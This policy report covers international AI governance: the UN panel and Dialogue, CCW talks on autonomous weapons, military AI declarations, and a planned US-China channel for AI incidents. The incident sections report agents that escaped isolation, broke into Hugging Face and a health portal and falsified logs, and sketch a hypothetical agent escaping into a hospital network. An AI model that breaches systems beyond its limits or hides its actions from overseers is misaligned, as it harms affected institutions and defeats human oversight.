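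The formal outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, which identified four "areas of emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET). The first was that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it. The second was that unequal access to computing power, data and skills still determines which countries benefit. Protecting human rights and children was another recurring theme. No government had to sign or vote on the summary, so it is the two diplomats' account of what they heard and is not binding.

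### The plan for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report that year. The meeting should go further than the first because its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance.

Agreeing on a text will be harder than writing a summary, because governments will have to accept the wording. They could settle on general statements about opportunity and risk, as they did at Bletchley. A more useful text for dual-use AI would name a few things that states need to know about one another's models and explain how they could learn them without exposing secrets. Even that text would only feed into later discussions, beginning with the UN's review of its digital agreement during the session that opens in September 2027.

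At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue in their present form. The experts' terms run until February 2029, so the Assembly could change their mandate while they are serving. This gives states a chance to correct mistakes, including the breadth of the military exclusion. But the panel will publish its first full report shortly before its most important readers decide its future, which could make its members more cautious.

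### The two assessments compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the decision to the first report | About six months | About 21 months, fewer than five of them after the appointments |
| Later reports | Yearly, with short updates in between | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | The same, plus health, education, farming, jobs, culture and the environment |
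| Control of the text | The chair and the other experts | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Unpublished evidence | No right to demand it | No right to demand it |
| Political standing | Governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members, over American opposition |

The UN took much longer to set up its panel, but the panel then wrote quickly. Its report covers far more subjects in fewer pages, which suits a health or education ministry that wants an overview. Officials who must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release will learn more from the Safety Report.

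Both assessments are weak on unpublished evidence. The UN panel writes that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Safety Report has a slight advantage because Britain's AI Security Institute, which provides its secretariat, also tests models before release. Its writers therefore work close to people who have seen confidential results, but they cannot use those results in a public report without the developer's consent. Ressa wanted independent evaluators and official statisticians to have access that protects users' privacy. That would help measure AI's effects on jobs, but developers would still have commercial and security reasons to withhold the results of dangerous-capability tests.

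The UN panel has a stronger mandate than the Safety Report because 117 states voted for its members. It can also reach governments that were not invited to any summit. States did not vote on the Safety Report, so it has less formal authority, but its opponents also had no occasion to register their opposition.

When both assessments reach the same conclusion, a government should not count them as two independent opinions. Bengio leads both efforts, and the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report in at least seven places, including for the evidence dilemma. The panel's reference list contains the Safety Report twice, under different numbers. The overlap saves work and keeps the terms consistent, but an error in the first assessment could easily pass into the second.

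### Effects on policy

The effects of the summits are easier to trace than those of the scientific reports. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and many have since done so, although competition and new laws also gave them reasons to. The network of government AI institutes grew out of the same meeting and later ran the joint tests.

No government is known to have passed a law, delayed a model or changed a military programme in response to a finding in either assessment. The assessments may have had some influence through the people who worked on them. Bengio, for instance, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code deals with many of the risks that his report describes, but its drafters might have included them without it.

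At the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs of the Dialogue found emerging agreement on unequal access to AI, a few days after the panel had emphasised the same subject. But on 15 June, two weeks before the panel published its findings, the United Nations had already announced "Bridging AI divides" as one of the Dialogue's themes. The panel may have given governments better figures for a discussion they already wanted to have.

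The panel has existed for less than a year, so the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence that it will never have any. The first climate assessment took two years to help produce a convention. The New York dialogue will be a fairer test, provided someone records governments' positions before the 2027 report comes out. If a state then accepts a common understanding it had resisted, and cites the panel's evidence as the reason, the panel can reasonably claim to have changed that state's position.

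## Talks on military AI

The UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue are limited to non-military subjects, so states discuss military AI elsewhere. The oldest talks, on autonomous weapons, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

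### How the expert group works

Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party may take part. Most of the experts are diplomats, military lawyers and officers who represent their governments.

The group met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into one draft and revised it as they commented. The group treated no part of the draft as final until all of it was agreed, so a state that had accepted a definition in March could still reopen it in September.

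Acheson (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that observers include states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups. Observers can suggest wording, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) often does, but states can also meet without them. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that delegates held two evenings of consultations during the March 2026 session with no civil society groups in the room.

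| Years | What the parties set out to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | Hold informal talks among experts | A standing expert group |
| 2017 to 2019 | Discuss the technology and the law | Eleven guiding principles, among them that people remain responsible for how they use weapons |
| 2021 | Decide on the next step at a Review Conference | More discussion, after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules |
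| 2024 to 2026 | Write elements of an instrument, whatever its legal form | A report that every party accepted |
| 2027 to 2028 | Write the instrument and advise on whether it should bind | Still open |

### What the experts agreed on

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. A week later, the American delegate singled out the report's description of autonomous weapons, on which states had failed to agree for years, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

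On the last day the chair explained how to read the final version, according to another United Nations transcript. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not the purpose its makers designed it for, and on who picks the targets. If a crew identifies a column of six tanks and fires a missile that chooses which of the six to hit, the missile would fall outside the description, because the crew determined the group of targets. A drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley fits the description, because people chose only a category. The same drone seems to count even when an operator approves every strike, since it could attack without approval.

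Because the rule focuses on capability, a state cannot exempt a weapon by calling it a reconnaissance drone. But this focus also makes the rule hard to check, because a software update can change whether a drone is covered without changing anything an observer could see. This is another example of the problem of low distinguishability.

The group found it harder to agree on human control. In 2023 it concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The December draft added that people should be able to switch a weapon off in time, and that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission settings, for instance through machine learning in the field. In March 2026 the United States refused the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human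 judgement and care", Varella reports. By September the United States had accepted a text that refers to both control and human judgment.

States can still read those words very differently. Turkey put on record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. A commander who limits a drone to a twenty-kilometre square, six hours and a list of vehicle types could claim to have exercised control, even if nobody looked at any target before the drone struck it.

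States reached consensus by leaving out some proposed limits. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had asked the group in August for two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. The other, which earlier drafts had included, would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would have ruled out targets such as a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon arrives. In November, the ICRC was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

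Austria complained in September that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France said the missing elements included limits on systems that alter their own mission settings. This may be the most serious gap for AI, because a weapon that learns in use may stop behaving as it did when lawyers and engineers reviewed it.

Militaries can also use general-purpose models in combat without anyone building a new weapon. Shortly before the March session, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to Varella, OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.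 The clause's strength depends on those requirements, and the September report adds none that binds the United States.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. Over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft when the March session began, and over 70 when it ended. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the convention among the supporters, just over half of the convention's members. CNA reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations wanted the states to finish negotiating within a year.

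Russia had explained its opposition in September. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, since existing law already applies to weapons that use AI, and it wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. That argument has some merit, because a weapon that reliably recognises a tank may endanger fewer civilians than unguided artillery. But it depends on evidence that the weapon is reliable, so it is a better argument for rules on testing than for having no new rules.

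The other sceptics wanted different things. The United States asked for more time, more sessions each year and technical subgroups to work out how existing law applies. India favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies or hindering peaceful research. Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

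The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled for a word reported as "develop" or "elaborate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) notes that the procedural disputes also prevented the parties from reviewing how well they apply the convention, at a time of rising civilian casualties.

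The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A diplomat quoted in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge) said the military powers had put up many obstacles but that a protocol remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said the states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

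The mandates give some support to both readings. The old mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted, was for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The new one is for the instrument itself, so the experts have to produce a text that states could adopt. But they could fulfil it with a voluntary code, and the question that divided the parties in 2026 will come up again in 2028. An early sign of progress would be a proposal from the United States or Russia for a prohibition that goes beyond existing law.

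### Declarations and resolutions

States have also taken up military AI as a whole, and not only weapons, in three places where nobody has a veto.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first one, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint that followed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a list of principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the list. The texts were still voluntary but had become more concrete, which probably put some governments off, though relations between Washington and Europe had also worsened.

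The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that endorse it say they will review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems within clearly defined uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These practices are useful for any armed force, but no one checks whether the endorsers follow them. The final text also omits an early version's commitment to human control over nuclear weapons.

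In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The United States, which had supported a milder resolution a year earlier, voted against. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called for negotiations, with 163 states in favour.

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it obliges states to do |
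|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | Nothing; it states shared concerns |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China | Nothing; it sets out principles |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | 35 states, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine | The United States and China | Nothing; it encourages testing, training and sharing of information |
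| Political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, led by the United States | China and Russia | Nothing in law; endorsers promise internal safeguards |
| Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 states | Russia and North Korea voted against | Nothing; it affirms that international law applies and invites states' views |
| Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 states | The other 30 UN members opposed it, abstained or did not vote | Nothing; it calls for negotiations |

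The 163 votes are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they seem. At least 35 of the states that cast them are not parties to the convention and could not have taken part in its decision. Others voted to negotiate an "instrument" without saying that it should bind them, which helps explain why only about 100 countries asked for binding rules a month later. A government also risks very little by voting for a resolution if it expects a rival to stop the talks anyway.

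### Three confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes one state less likely to misread another. For example, two navies that disagree about whether autonomous weapons should exist can still tell each other before they test one. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested several such measures for military AI, including rules on incidents modelled on a naval agreement.

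A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to give the launch and impact areas. A navy could similarly announce an exercise of thirty unmanned boats, giving the area, the hours, whether the boats will carry live weapons, and whom to call. It could withhold the boats' range, their software and what they are practising.

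Suppose a coast guard sees such boats approaching and puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent. Its neighbour announces 95 percent of real exercises, and an attacker would send a false notice 20 percent of the time. If a notice has arrived, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 percent. If none has arrived, it is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

These figures are invented, but the effect is general. Once notices become routine, a missing one is alarming, and an official who forgets to send it could start the crisis the system was meant to prevent. Notification therefore needs a telephone line staffed at all hours. It also works only for tests that other states can see. A laboratory trial of targeting software alarms nobody, and the state running it has strong reasons to keep it secret.

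**Marking of autonomous systems.** International rules at sea already require ships with restricted ability to manoeuvre to show a fixed pattern of lights. An unmanned boat could carry similar lights and send a radio code showing whether an operator is currently approving its actions. A captain who meets it would then know that a spoken warning may be useless and that keeping away is wiser.

A mark also makes the boat easier to hunt, so a navy would turn it off in wartime. A dishonest navy could also show the wrong mark in peacetime. Rivals might be more willing to attack a craft when they know nobody is on board. In 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate. The lack of a crew may have made the attack more tempting, but it also made the crisis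 easier to end.

**Incident rules.** The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, after years of close passes and collisions. Their ships were to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and signal their manoeuvres. The two navies also met every year to go through what had gone wrong. A version for autonomous craft could have five rules:

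1. The state that sends out a craft answers for what it does, as it would for a ship with a crew.
2. The software keeps a minimum distance and never aims a weapon at the other side's vessels in peacetime.
3. A named officer answers a call about a craft's behaviour within an hour.
4. A state that recovers the other side's craft returns it within a fixed time.
5. The two sides review the year's incidents together and report what they have changed.

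The fourth rule would have been useful in December 2016, when the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. The fifth would need to go further than it did in 1972. An admiral can discipline a reckless captain, but a software fault may be present in every craft of the same type, so the other side will want proof of a repair. The full sensor record would provide that proof but also reveal the range of the craft's sensors, so the parties could agree to exchange only positions, speeds and when the weapons became active.

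The naval and missile agreements exist, but no group of states has publicly adopted an AI version of any of these three measures. The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions is a broader statement of intent. In Geneva, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and described this exchange as itself a confidence-building measure. India asked for something similar. These exchanges would be more useful to lawyers than to radar crews. Turkey has stated that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

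### Whether the consensus rule is the obstacle

Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" the consensus rule. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, made a similar complaint after the 2021 Review Conference, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A two-thirds majority of the convention's parties is 86 states, so the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules could probably have won a vote. The rule also weakens texts long before anyone formally objects. In March, Belgium's delegate warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

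A treaty binds only the states that join it. Even if a majority had adopted a protocol in November, Russia and the United States could have refused to ratify it. Something like this happened with landmines. After the convention's parties agreed only on weak limits in 1996, Canada and others negotiated a complete ban outside the convention, which more than 160 states joined, but not the United States, Russia, China or India. Russia has since used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours have left the ban. But the ban also led many other armies to destroy their stocks, and the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared.

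The same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995 despite its consensus rule, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually accepted the ban. But such lasers promised little military advantage, whereas an autonomous drone is valuable in a war like the one in Ukraine because it can keep flying towards its target after jamming has cut its radio link. So the consensus rule is enough to explain why the 100 countries have no treaty, but Russia and the United States would probably still refuse new limits under any other voting rule.

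A treaty joined only by willing states would help most to limit the spread of autonomous weapons to smaller armies and armed groups, because its members could refuse to make or export them. It would help least with the rivalry between the strongest states. It would probably achieve less than the landmine ban did, because a mine is a recognisable product with no civilian use, while a cheap autonomous drone can run on ordinary chips and image-recognition software that anyone can download.

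Leaving the convention would also have drawbacks. South Korea and South Africa warned in September that splitting the work between forums would deepen divisions, and the agreed description of autonomous weapons carries more weight because Russia, China and the United States all accepted it. But supporters of a treaty do not have to choose yet, because they could work in the expert group until 2028 while drafting their own treaty with the same description. A state that can block the only available text has little reason to compromise, but it might have more reason if a hundred other states had a second text ready to sign.

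## The United States-China dialogue and the incidents of 2026

The United States and China have also discussed AI in bilateral talks, where no third country can hold up an agreement. Their first official meeting on the subject took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

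Neither government is known to have explained why the talks lapsed. The United States had come to discuss risks, while China wanted relief from chip controls. Eight months after they met, President Trump took office with other priorities. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials supported the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

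### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

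The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. For a week after the attack ended, the company best able to explain it did not know of its own likely role, so nobody could have sent a warning through a hotline between governments.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA does not report when OpenAI discovered the breach or when it told the Australian government. Those dates would show how much an incident channel could have helped, because a channel could have shortened only the time between OpenAI discovering the breach and the government learning of it. With earlier notice, officials could have closed the portal, found out which records the agent had reached and told the patients sooner.

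The channel that Washington and Beijing have since agreed on would not have helped Australia, because Australia is not part of it. Australia already has close intelligence ties with the United States, and both belong to the network of AI institutes, so another telephone line might have added little. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within hours would probably have been more useful.

The two countries had agreed to the talks in May, before these incidents, but the incidents may have given the talks a subject. Before July, a government that wanted to discuss runaway AI agents had mostly test results and hypothetical cases to show. By September, it could point to a break-in and ask what would have happened if the platform had been Chinese. But Xi was also due in Washington that month, and officials preparing a summit look for something both leaders can announce. A single case is not enough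 to tell how much the incidents mattered and how much the summit did.

### The September agreement

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. The Americans kept the discussion away from chip controls, which had divided the two sides in Geneva, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen the issue. The first Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the proposal.

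The officials in charge had changed too. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the AI discussion within the regular trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Wallstreetcn's report of a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that mechanism. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs an institute that tests AI models. Because the AI discussion is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt it.

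After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both sides said they would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (New Vision, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

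The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so taken literally it would exclude both of the summer's incidents. Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of an AI dialogue and stressed the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

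### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the agreement: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

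A commander who personally orders an attack by a thousand drones, then lets each drone choose its own targets, would comply with the second version of the rule but not the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence is consistent with Bessent's account, but also with there being no specific agreement about weapons. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered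 much less, but it was firmer because both governments published it.

The following table separates what both governments have confirmed from what only one side has said:

| Point | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Announced in September | Confirmed in September |
| Further talks on AI | Announced in September | Confirmed in September |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | Announced in September | Confirmed in September |
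| The name "super intelligence" | The White House says both agreed | Its spokesman kept saying "AI" |
| AI should remain under human control | Bessent named this as an aim before the trip | In its account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| No major military operation without a person | Bessent, in a television interview | Its account names no limits on military systems |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent said he expected it | No known commitment |

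Bessent took part in the trip and leads the dialogue, so his account deserves some weight. But a Chinese officer could not look up what Xi had promised. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

### The meeting due in November

The two governments had promised an exchange on AI by November, separate from the Shenzhen summit. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and cover the testing of advanced models, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gives 27 November as the agreed date. In a commentary for Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still said only that the meeting was due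 that month.

Neither government is known to have announced that the meeting took place or was postponed. This silence is weak evidence that it did not happen, since China's Commerce Ministry described the September talks within days. But officials may have met quietly, or may be waiting to announce any result at their presidents' next meeting.

Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). According to RMF24's Polish report *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*, Trump told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, without specifying the rank of its delegation.

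Other news in December has been about rivalry. On 4 December, the Chinese foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Members of Congress want to add further chip measures to this month's defence bill, including a requirement that exported chips be able to report their location (Lianhe Zaobao, *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*). The same article describes a speech in which Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, said he hoped 2027 would be a "year of implementation" and listed four priorities for the relationship. He did not list AI, though it could fall under his fourth priority, coordination on global governance.

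### What an incident channel needs

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A government can pass on only what it knows, so companies must be required to report incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports go to a state office, and an agent's entry into a foreign network might not count as a critical safety incident unless it hurt someone. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but they are aimed at the victims of attacks. A developer whose agent had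 attacked someone else might not have to report anything. Each country would need a rule that gets developers' reports to the office that runs the channel within hours.

The two governments must also agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Paul Triolo, the consultant VOA interviewed, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to internet resources in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold produces many alerts about minor intrusions, which officials may stop reading, while a high one delays the first alert until the damage is done. The two countries could use both, with technical staff exchanging notices about intrusions and ministers hearing only about serious harm, much like the graded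 response levels Liu Chong has proposed. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both presidents should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Both sides would need technical staff who can understand the messages. Triolo thinks these staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would need authority to answer simple questions without a minister's approval, because getting permission for every reply would make them not much faster than diplomats.

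Finally, the channel must protect sensitive information, and Triolo thinks its durability depends on this. Protection could also make warnings arrive earlier. Suppose a warning costs the sender E in embarrassment and lost secrets, whether or not it proves correct. A correct warning is worth S to the sender, mainly because the other country will not mistake an accident for an attack. If p is the probability that the sender's own system is responsible, a warning is worthwhile when

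p > E/S

If S is 4 and E is 1 (invented figures), the government waits until it is 25 percent sure before sending the warning. A standard form that leaves out the model's name and design might reduce E to 0.4. The government would then send the warning when it is 10 percent sure, which could be many hours sooner.

### One incident over twenty-four hours

This hypothetical case uses Chan's example of an AI accident that shuts down a hospital. An American company is testing an agent in California. It is 8 p.m. in Washington and 9 a.m. the next day in Chengdu, in western China.

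| Hour | What happens | What could stall it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves its test environment and enters a hospital's network in Chengdu | Nobody has noticed |
| 2 | Doctors lose access to patient records, and the hospital reports an attack from American computers | Chinese officials may suspect the US government and prepare a response |
| 5 | The company's monitoring software flags the traffic, and an engineer stops the test | The company may not notice for days, as at Hugging Face |
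| 9 | Engineers conclude that the agent reached a hospital in China | The agent may have falsified its logs |
| 11 | The company tells the US government | Its lawyers may advise waiting if no rule sets a deadline |
| 13 | American officials decide to send a warning | They may argue about whether lost records count as serious harm |
| 14 | Washington calls Beijing, where it is 11 p.m. | The person who answers may not understand the message or know whom to wake |
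| 16 | Chinese staff ask which computers the agent reached and whether it left anything running | Washington may not want to reveal how the company monitors its agents, and Beijing may not want to describe the hospital's network |
| 20 | The hospital removes what the agent left behind and restores its records | Chinese security officials may suspect that the instructions are a trick |
| 24 | The governments agree on what to tell the public | A leak may force one of them to accuse the other first |

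The telephone call takes a few minutes. Most of the delay comes before it, inside the company and the US government. From hour 2 to hour 14, China has evidence of an attack but no explanation, and an official in Beijing is most likely to recommend retaliation during those hours.

Two changes would shorten that period. First, American officials could send a brief initial message at about hour 6, saying that an American system may have caused trouble on foreign networks and that they are checking. This requires the company to report before it is certain. Second, China could use the channel to ask Washington whether an American developer had lost control of an agent, since it already knows at hour 2 that the traffic came from American computers. Washington could then call the handful of companies that run such tests. Bessent's description covers warnings about a country's own models, but a question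 from the victim would be quicker whenever the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did.

The channel is much better suited to accidents than to deliberate attacks, Sisson's other category. A government that had ordered an attack would not report it, and might even send a false notice of an accident. Washington and Beijing could still warn each other about criminals who use AI, since neither wants to be blamed for them.

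### Track II dialogues

Experts have discussed these problems in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial international talks that often take place with the governments' knowledge. Participants can test an idea without committing anyone to it, and governments don't suffer a negotiating defeat if a proposal fails.

The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together mainly Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Another participant, Xue Lan, heads an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

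At the Beijing meeting, the scientists proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice, they called for national AI safety authorities to cooperate on emergency preparedness, including model registration, incident reporting and tripwires. The Shanghai statement focused on systems that might deceive their developers and escape human control.

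Neither government is known to have credited the dialogues, though some official texts resemble these statements. The Venice proposal for incident reporting came two years before Bessent's, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models that deceive evaluators. But officials could have read about deception in published research, and the summer's incidents gave them their own reason to want a channel. The dialogues' influence is easier to trace among campaigners, since the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses almost the same example about systems that copy or improve themselves.

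An episode from the nuclear test talks shows what better evidence would look like. In September 1962, Americans and Soviets at a Pugwash conference, a meeting of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons, proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each other's countries. In a December letter, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The idea was specific and unusual, and it went from the conference to the letter in three months, but it did not lead to a complete test ban.

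A closer parallel to the Shenzhen understanding is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019 and has discussed limits on military AI. It preceded the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but many people outside the dialogue had also recommended such a statement. Track II dialogues probably help most by giving officials people to call and wording that the other side has already seen. Minutes or memoirs may eventually show whether this dialogue helped in those ways.

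### Whether the channel will last

The rivalry between the two countries supports the sceptics' view. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the controls while he prepared the dialogue. After the summit, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

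Trump's position is unclear. Mint reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. That same week in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies. A notification channel is compatible with that position, but common testing standards or a joint limit on AI agents might not be. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

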